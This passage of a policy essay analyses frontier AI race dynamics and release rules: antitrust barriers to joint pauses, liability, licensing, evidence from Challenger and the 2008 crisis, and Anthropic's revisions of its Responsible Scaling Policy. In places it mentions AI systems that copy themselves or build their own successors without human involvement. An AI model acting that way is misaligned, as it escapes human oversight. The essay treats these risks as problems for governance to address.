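Suppose all frontier developers agree to hold back any model with more than a 2% risk of disaster, and inspectors can see everything they do. Their next models each carry a 5% risk, but every company estimates it at 1%. They all release their models, and the inspectors find no breach. The agreement has ended the race but has not corrected the companies' estimates. The companies may also have set the limit too high, since they chose it with the same mistaken view of the danger.

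One solution is to let an outside assessor make the final judgment about the risk. Another is to limit something that nobody has to estimate, such as computing power or time. Amodei's November essay recommends a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Officials would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable, but the wait would apply even if everyone believed the model was safe.

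Lifland estimates that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would like longer ones, and also favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. But such limits delay safe and dangerous models alike. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, which would make the rule more responsive but bring back the need for judgment.

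### Antitrust limits on agreements

In the United States, developers that agree to slow down may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

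Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact is much riskier. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The features that make a pause dependable, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

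A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

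On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs point to public endorsements of Amodei's proposals by leaders of the other companies on the day he published his September essay. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down alone. If the court adopts their view, the law will permit self-binding, which is a weak remedy for racing, but forbid the private coordination that could make restraint feasible.

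Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws also urged the laboratories to work together. Federal officials were more hostile. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Law360's headline about a broader request was *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

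They have reason to be suspicious, because companies that slow down together can save money and keep prices high. Joint restraint therefore appeals both to executives who fear a disaster and to those who want less competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

Official guidance on what antitrust law already permits may be a middle option between an exemption and a ban. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for such guidance. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, for example through Justice Department letters on particular plans. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its experts came from across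 the political spectrum. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also argues that democratic processes, not any one laboratory, should set the pace of AI development.

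### Why liability depends on belief

Liability raises L, the developer's own loss in a disaster, and leaves the decision to the developer. To deter a release, L has to be greater than (B + R) / q. With B = 2, the loss must exceed these amounts:

| | Developer believes the risk is 5% | Developer believes the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **No race (R = 0)** | 40 | 200 |
| **Race (R = 6)** | 160 | 800 |

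A penalty of 100 would stop a developer that has no rivals and judges the risk accurately, but not one that believes the risk is 1%. Larger penalties can make up for the error, but only up to what the company can pay. In the earlier example, a disaster costs the developer 100 and everyone else 900. If the developer had to pay the full 1,000, it would hold back in all four cases. But a company with assets of 100 can't pay that much, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

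Compulsory insurance could help with both poor judgment and rational racing. Suppose a developer must insure against the full loss of 1,000 before release, and the insurer correctly puts the risk at 5%. The premium would be at least 50, far more than the 8 the developer gains by releasing in a race, so release would be unprofitable whatever the developer believed about the risk. But the insurer would need enough capital to pay the claim and would have to price a disaster that has never happened.

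Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that legal standard, a company might escape liability if the whole industry had underestimated the danger, because its mistake would look reasonable.

Amodei also argues that complying with AI regulation shouldn't by itself protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes a similar position on compliance. If a government license brought immunity, a developer would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

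### Licensing and the current proposals

Licensing can address both diagnoses. It replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with a regulator's, and it holds rivals to the same standard, so a developer that has to hold back doesn't lose out to them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three proposals from company leaders. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases as soon as it was established. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision, similar to FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman has suggested an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage. A review that competitors can decline without losing market access may improve judgment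 but will do little about the race. Altman's forum would have the widest reach, if countries joined it.

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of new frontier models.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
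5. The law paces the frontier of AI development.

The first three remedies mainly improve risk estimates, and the last two mainly restrain the race. Amodei would let the government use a defined administrative process to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own.

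A regulator doesn't have to be very good to improve on a badly biased company. Take the earlier model whose risk is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. Counting only the developer's gain of 2 and its possible loss of 100, release is worth 1 if the model is safer and −7 if it is more dangerous. If the regulator makes the wrong decision with probability e in both cases, its decisions are worth

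0.5(1 − e) − 3.5e = 0.5 − 4e

on average. This beats a complete ban, which is worth 0, if the regulator errs less than one time in eight. A regulator that tossed a coin would average −1.5, still better than the −3 from an executive who always releases. But in this example the average model is too dangerous to release. If most models were safe, coin tosses could easily do more harm than a reckless executive. A central regulator's mistakes also affect every company at once.

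Even a competent regulator can fail if its rules cover too few models or uses. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a government framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review of frontier models, with limits on employees' access during the review. Companies that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit models. Rules that cover only public releases would also leave developers free to use dangerous models internally to speed up their own research.

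An American license can remove the R that comes from American rivals, but not from Chinese ones. Much of the pressure then falls on the government, whose officials may race or misjudge the risk just as executives might. Amodei's third step, global coordination, addresses this gap but depends more on verification than his other steps do.

Existing measures and those before Congress address different parts of the problem. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord provides for internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, none of them legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). These measures could improve a company's judgment, but a company could comply with all of them and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

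The European Union's Code of Practice has stronger legal backing. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate their models. Companies can decline to sign, but the EU's AI Act still binds them if they offer models in Europe, and it provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This reduces the advantage of cutting corners in the European market, wherever the developer is based. But each signatory writes its own criteria, so an error they all make could go uncorrected unless the EU's AI Office catches it.

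Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses more causes of a bad release than the other two. It would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, which is a long time if the race is as close as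 developers believe.

| Remedy | If judgment is at fault | If payoffs are at fault | If both are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public promise its author can revise** | Weak, because the author can sincerely amend it | Abandoned or costly, unless rivals respond by holding back | Weakest, because breaking it must cost the most |
| **Fixed delay before release or amendment** | Helps if it brings new evidence or new reviewers | Helps if rivals wait too, or if notice lets them respond | Helps if it binds everyone, whatever they believe |
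| **Independent assessor** | Strong, if the developer can't choose or overrule the assessor | Weak alone, but can verify an agreement | Needs enforcement against all rivals |
| **Conditional commitment** | Fails if nobody thinks the danger point has arrived | Works if rivals see breaches early | Needs early detection and an outside judge of the risk |
| **Verified agreement** | Fails if the limit depends on the developers' own estimates | Strong where it is lawful and covers the main rivals | Strong with an outside assessor or a limit on compute or time |
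| **Liability** | Weak, because a low estimate shrinks the expected penalty | Works if the penalty exceeds the gain from racing and the company can pay | Needs a very large penalty or compulsory insurance |
| **Licensing** | Works if the regulator judges better than the developer | Works against the rivals and uses it covers | Works if the regulator has both good judgment and enough reach |

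## How to tell misjudgment from rational racing

The same release can result from misjudgment, which calls for a stricter assessor, or from rational racing, which calls for a treaty with rivals, so it matters whether an observer could tell them apart. The observer also has to consider whether the developer has found its models to be safer than the rule's author feared, in which case neither remedy is needed.

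In the release decision, misjudgment means that q (the risk the developer believes in) has slipped below p (the risk the evidence supports), rational racing means that R is large, and learning means that p and q have fallen together. Nobody outside the company can see these quantities, but the three hypotheses predict different conduct:

| What happens | Misjudgment | Rational racing | Learning |
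|---|---|---|---|
| **The board accepts a higher, independent estimate** | It holds the model back | It releases anyway | This rarely comes up, because outsiders with the same evidence also reach a low estimate |
| **The developer gains a lead, or a law binds its rivals** | No change | More caution | No change |
| **A launch gets close** | Estimates fall without new evidence and recover later | Estimates stay put | Estimates follow the evidence, up as well as down |
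| **Insiders make private choices** | They act as if the risk were low | They protect themselves | They act as if the risk were low, and are usually right |
| **Someone proposes a rule for everyone** | They see little need for it | They want it, if someone can enforce it | They want a rule that new evidence can change |

If the race itself lowers a developer's estimate of the risk, the developer will show signs of both misjudgment and racing. A comfortable lead would make it more careful and also raise its estimate of the risk.

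### Showing decision-makers an independent estimate

Suppose a board believes a model's risk is 1%, and outside reviewers tell it the risk is 5%. With the earlier numbers (B = 2, L = 100), a board that accepts the new figure holds the model back if it has no rivals to fear, but still releases it if it would lose 6 by falling behind. Its decision after the review therefore seems to show whether misjudgment or racing was the cause.

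This works only if the board believes the reviewers. A board that privately sticks to 1% will release the model, and an observer may mistake its stubbornness for a rational response to the race. The observer needs to know both the board's decision and its own estimate, given in confidence before and after the review.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake, thinking the review corrected the board's judgment when it only raised L, the developer's loss from a disaster. A written warning may raise L because it helps anyone who later sues the developer. If L goes from 100 to 170, a board that put the chance of disaster at 5% all along now compares a gain of 8 with an expected loss of 8.5, and it holds back.

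The company may also know something that the reviewers don't. If the two sides disagree, the reviewers should see everything the company saw and estimate again. If they come down to the company's 1%, its extra evidence probably explains the disagreement. If they stay at their original 5%, that evidence doesn't explain the company's confidence, although the reviewers could be wrong. They have their own reason to lean towards caution, because missing a disaster would embarrass them far more than causing an unnecessary delay.

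### Estimates before and after a launch

If pressure distorts judgment, estimates of risk should fall as a launch approaches and recover afterward. Honest learning shouldn't produce this pattern, because people who judge probabilities consistently can't expect their own estimates to fall. The earlier model's risk was equally likely to be 1% or 9%, so the right estimate before the test is 5%. The test will change that estimate to 1% or 9%, which still average 5%. Over many models, an honest company's upward revisions should therefore balance its downward ones. If its first estimates average 5% and its last ones 2%, either it started out too pessimistic or something other than evidence lowered them.

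The size of the revisions matters as well as their number. Suppose one model in ten carries a 50% risk and the other nine carry none. The average risk is again 5%, and honest testing lowers the estimate nine times out of ten, but the one rise of 45 points balances the nine falls of 5 points.

Looking only at released models would also give the wrong answer. An honest developer with no rivals releases the 1% models and shelves the 9% ones, so every released model has a record of falling estimates, and the rises appear only in the records of shelved models.

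Safeguards are another confounder, because developers often add them shortly before a launch and the true risk may drop in the last few weeks. An observer could control for this by asking for repeated risk estimates of the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

If a company's risk estimate rises after launch, pressure may have distorted the earlier estimate, or users may have found a real danger. An estimate that stays low doesn't rule out distortion, because the people who approved the release have a reason to keep defending it.

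Misjudgment can feel like learning to the people involved, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it in January 1986 although hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the official report first made her think of "amoral, calculating managers", but she later concluded that the decisions had seemed normal to NASA's staff. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her saying that nobody was "playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineers and managers had analysed the damage, seen later missions succeed, and gradually accepted more erosion. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she uses the case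 to challenge regulators' reliance on punishment, which assumes that organizations weigh the possible losses from misconduct against the gains. Her critics reply that NASA did make a choice, since it kept flying despite strong warnings in its flight data.

Past success is weak evidence that a risk is small. A developer whose releases each carry a 5% risk has about a 60% chance of getting through ten of them without a disaster. At 1%, the chance is about 90%. After ten safe releases, someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should be only about 60% confident that the risk is 1%.

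### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

The 2008 financial crisis raised a similar question about Wall Street. Bankers who sold mortgage securities might have seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses, or they might have believed in the market. Their conduct at work can't settle this, because they would have kept selling either way. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014), the study behind Bénabou's housing example, looked instead at what such people did with their own homes, where their pay gave them no reason to act against their beliefs.

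The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They compared these managers with two other groups of 400. The first group was stock analysts who worked for similar firms but did not cover homebuilders. These analysts also profited from the boom, which matters because people with large bonuses buy houses whatever they think of the market. The second group was lawyers who did not specialize in real estate, matched to the managers by age and place of work. The researchers used public records to trace the homes that all 1,200 people bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

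A manager who foresaw the crash could have shown it in any of four ways:

- selling homes in 2004–2006, before prices fell
- not buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one in those years
- making better-timed purchases and sales over the whole period
- spending less on homes relative to income, in the knowledge that the bonuses would not last.

The managers showed little sign of any of them. In 2005 they bought second homes or traded up about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many people already had several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers' rate was clearly higher than the analysts' but not clearly higher than the lawyers'. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, which had a bigger bubble, than around New York.

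The managers' trades also went badly. Measured against keeping the homes they had in 2000, they did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Those who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although sellers were the ones the public most suspected of knowing the truth.

The published figures differ in one respect from Bénabou's earlier summary, which described the managers as slower to sell as prices fell. The figures show that from 2007 the managers sold somewhat more often than the other groups, apparently because those who lost their jobs were more likely to sell.

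The study is strong evidence against the idea that these managers knowingly sold into a crash, but much weaker evidence about why they failed to see it coming. Cheng and colleagues note that bad incentives can distort beliefs, and that their tests can't distinguish this from other causes of unawareness. They also couldn't observe whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares, though such bets were costly and didn't closely track the price of any particular house. They didn't measure beliefs about subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit. A manager could have known those loans were bad and still expected prices in a wealthy suburb to hold up.

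The managers may also have judged the evidence as well as anyone could at the time. But in a preliminary draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), subtitled *Bad Incentives, Bad Models, or Bad Luck?*, real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. If people outside finance who knew the property market could do better, the managers' losses were not just bad luck. However, the published article compares the managers with lawyers from other fields, so this finding deserves less weight than the rest.

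A similar study of AI companies would also have trouble using the obvious measure, which is whether employees sell their shares. Cheng and colleagues avoided employees' trades in their own company's stock because loyalty affects such trades. Sales would also reflect expectations of only some disasters. An employee who expected a scandal and ruinous lawsuits would want to sell, but one who expected human extinction would gain nothing by selling, because the cash would be worthless too. Keeping shares is therefore compatible with almost any belief about the largest risks.

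Everyday choices might reveal how employees judge the smaller risks of their company's AI. For example, researchers could ask whether employees let the company's AI agents use their personal email and bank accounts. The researchers would have to account for free access, enthusiasm for the product and pressure from colleagues.

### Executives who had already cashed out

A cruder test is how much the executives themselves had at stake. The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two banks that collapsed in 2008, each lost more than $900 million on paper, and many commentators concluded from this that they must have failed to see the risk.

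Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of the period had been worth roughly $800 million at Bear Stearns and $600 million at Lehman. Both teams therefore made large net gains, and nobody had to return a bonus. They had also sold more shares before the firms collapsed than they still held at the time of the collapse.

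In terms of the release decision, the executives' own L was much smaller than their losses in 2008 suggested. They could gain from a strategy that raised profits for several years but made eventual ruin more likely. In *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), Bebchuk and colleagues asked whether the banks' risky decisions came from "hubris and errors in judgment" or from "flawed incentives". Their figures refute a popular argument for the first answer but don't establish the second. They acknowledge that the executives evidently did not expect the collapse, since they kept shares they were free to sell, and that pay may not have influenced the executives' decisions at all.

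This evidence fits with the housing study because the two cover different people and different beliefs. Mid-level managers could have sincerely believed in house prices while their superiors gambled with the firm. An executive could also have thought ruin unlikely and still taken more risk than they would have with all their own money at stake.

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that regulators can reform pay without settling whether bad incentives caused the last crisis, because they could cause the next one either way. This is persuasive for bonuses, since making executives wait for their money does little harm if the real problem was misjudgment. The argument is weaker for release rules, because a developer that binds itself can lose its lead if the real problem is the race.

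### Support for rules that bind everyone

A developer that races despite knowing the danger should want someone to stop every company from releasing. Suppose it puts the risk from its model at 5%. If every company releases, none gains an advantage over the others, so the developer expects 2 − 5 = −3. If a rule holds everyone back, it gets 0. A developer that puts the risk at 1% expects 2 − 1 = 1 from a general release, so the same rule would leave it worse off by 1. With these numbers, a developer that sincerely supports the rule probably puts the risk above 2%, or above a somewhat lower threshold if it also counts the harm that rivals' models could do to it.

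But support is not always sincere. A company can praise a rule it expects legislators to reject. A leading developer may want everyone to stop while it is ahead, and a large company may welcome paperwork that smaller competitors can't afford. A developer may think only its rivals are careless and expect its own models to pass. Opposition is also hard to interpret, because someone who takes the risk seriously can still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

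The terms that a company asks for may be more informative. A company that fears being undercut has a strong reason to ask for inspections and penalties. One that has persuaded itself that the risk is low may accept inspections but want to keep the power to judge its own models. A company with new evidence can publish it and ask an outside body to revise the rule. An observer should give the most weight to support that requires the company to give something up, such as private lobbying for the same strict text that it endorses in public.

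### Whether a lead brings caution

If the race is the problem, a developer should become more careful when it pulls ahead or when a law holds its rivals back. But a company may be ahead because it cut corners, so leaders could look more reckless than followers even if a lead makes any given company more careful. Leaders also tend to have more money for safety work and more dangerous models to spend it on. A law that binds rivals usually brings inspectors and fines, which change q and L as well as R.

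The best natural test would come if a rival were delayed for an unrelated reason, such as a data center fire. If the developer then spent longer on safety tests, the race had probably been rushing it. If its risk estimates also rose without new evidence, the race had probably been affecting its beliefs too.

In a laboratory, researchers can set the conditions themselves. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in July 2026 with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, whom they recruited online to play competing technology companies:

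1. In each round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5.
2. A safe player earned 1 point if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending.
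4. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split it.
5. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, times a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants read the exact risk formula beforehand, had to pass a comprehension test, and saw their current risk on the screen in each round, so they did not have to judge the risk for themselves. The experiment therefore shows how people act in a race when they are told the danger, but it can't show whether competition makes people underestimate it.

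Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their main preregistered predictions. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. Participants in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time.

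A rival's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. In their planned analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

### When unsafe play was the best reply

The payoffs show how much of this behavior was rational. A race lasted nine rounds on average. If both players are always safe, each earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6, but at a maximum risk of 60% has only a 40% chance of keeping it, for an average of 48.6. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

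| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Unsafe play is better against a safe rival if the maximum risk is below about 51%, and against an unsafe rival if it is below about 92%. At a maximum risk of 10%, a player should therefore play unsafe whatever the rival does, and both players even earn slightly more when both play unsafe than when both play safe.

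At both 60% and 90% the players are in an assurance game, but they need much more trust in their rival at 60%. If a rival is either always safe or always unsafe, a player at 60% should be safe only if the chance of a safe rival is above about 68%. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. A calculating player would therefore be much more careful at 90%, yet participants behaved almost identically in the two groups.

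Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which complicates the comparison. A player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival and then plays safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries only a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. A player who promises to be safe whatever happens therefore gives the rival an incentive to play unsafe.

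Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han modeled, the best against an always-unsafe rival at 90% is to start with a safe move and then copy the rival. The player stays half a step behind, gives up the prize and avoids the setback, earning 16.6 points instead of 6.8. Copying this rival means making unsafe moves, so some of the unsafe moves at 90% may have been shrewd.

Even so, participants don't seem to have calculated carefully. In the researchers' model, players tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. If they copy success reliably, about 98% of moves are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 2% when it is 90%. The model came close to participants' actual behavior only when the researchers assumed that players copied success weakly and often tried strategies at random. The experiment is good evidence that people will race when they know the risk, and some evidence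 that they do so in response to each other. It is much weaker evidence that they race because they have worked out that racing is in their interest.

The finding about falling behind is also tentative because it came from exploratory analysis. When both players had just been safe, the one ahead was less likely to be unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant only when the researchers also controlled for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship was reversed.

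Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much competition contributed. To find out, researchers would need to have some participants develop the technology alone. They would also need to have some estimate the risk from ambiguous evidence, without a formula. Combining the two changes would produce release decisions in all four cases, with and without a race and with and without room for misjudgment.

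Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, seven models chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. In an audit, a separate small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but answered only 17% of questions about expected payoffs correctly. The results are exploratory, but they show that a player can know the rules of a race and make plausible moves without being able to work out their expected payoffs.

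## What developers' conduct from 2023 to 2026 shows

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the fullest public record of any release rule. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a list of the changes. The record for other developers is patchier, consisting mostly of clauses in their rules, press reports and, in 2026, a few decisions to hold models back. None of this shows what a company's leaders really thought the risk was, but some of it fits one diagnosis better than the others.

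### Anthropic's policy from the pause commitment to version 3.4

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready in time, except in an "extreme emergency".

In October 2024 Anthropic kept this commitment but loosened the rules for applying it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. Models that could survive and copy themselves without help would now trigger more testing instead of the stronger safeguards the first version had required. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research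 and widened the escape clause to cover careless rivals.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, a set of safeguards it activated the same month. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

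Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model won't lead to catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone. It called this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises a roadmap of public safety goals, which it grades itself against, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

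Anthropic amended the new policy four times in under five months. Some changes strengthened it, such as one in April that let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Others weakened it, such as one in July that promised to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careful, careless or far behind

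An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to** | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument** | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
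| **Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

None of these covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is the situation that drives a race. For that case, Anthropic has said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The second commitment is a version of "I hold if you hold", but a single competitor without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all four would have them only about 41% of the time. The commitment also binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence of those safeguards. Anthropic remains free to go ahead whenever the evidence is unclear, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation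 it is in.

The first two commitments also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed. In February, a model would have qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the definition required either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included AI's own contribution. Anthropic specified that the second test compares progress with its earlier pace, not with what it would have been without AI tools.

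If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, then AI would have doubled the speed of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's reason is fair, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady pace is no sign of that. But Anthropic is also redefining a threshold as its own models approach it.

### Racing, bent judgment or learning

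Anthropic blamed the race for the February change, but its statement is weak evidence because this is the most flattering explanation available. The company's current recommendations are better evidence. It still recommends expensive safeguards to every developer at similar thresholds, which it would have little reason to do if its leaders had decided that the danger was small. It withdrew only its promise to meet that standard even if other developers did not. The first commitment in the appendix also fits the race explanation, since it applies when no rival is close and R, the loss from falling behind, is therefore small.

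Two facts fit this explanation less well. Anthropic acknowledged in both February and July that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". And its 2024 escape clause already covered careless rivals, so it could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause if it became necessary. One possible answer is that a company probably loses less trust by rewriting its policy early than by invoking an escape clause once it has a dangerous model.

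The evidence that pressure distorted judgment concerns timing and motive. Anthropic relaxed its standard on insiders in the same month it had to meet that standard. Its argument for the change may well be right, but it could have made it months earlier, when nothing depended on the answer. Critics of Karnofsky's defence of the new policy also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders, including Karnofsky, stood to make a great deal of money when the company went public, as it did in November 2026. That gave them a reason to fool themselves about the risk, but equally a reason to take it knowingly.

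Other facts count against this reading. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for a year, and he described the pressure on Anthropic's judgment more frankly than someone at a company in denial probably would. Anthropic had also activated ASL-3 while the evidence was still unclear. Nothing in the public record shows that it rated any model's risk lower than the evidence supported.

Some of the earlier changes look like learning. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic concluded that the self-copying abilities it had first worried about didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. But most of what its defenders say they learned before 2026 was about politics. Karnofsky told critics that the political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes. Another defender of the policy said that release rules had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

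In the release decision, that is a discovery about R. Anthropic had hoped that similar rules would soon bind its rivals, and learned that they probably wouldn't. This didn't make its own models any safer, so it explains the February change only through its effect on the race.

The critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned, but they felt that removing the pause rule broke a promise on which some people had based career decisions. One argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they could rewrite the rule if they didn't. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His reply is relevant to whether Anthropic acted in bad faith, but the critic's point about the rule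 holds whether or not it did.

Racing is the best of the three explanations for the February change because it explains why Anthropic dropped the promise but kept the recommendation. Neither a lower estimate of the risk nor new evidence about the models would explain that.

### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI, Google and Meta

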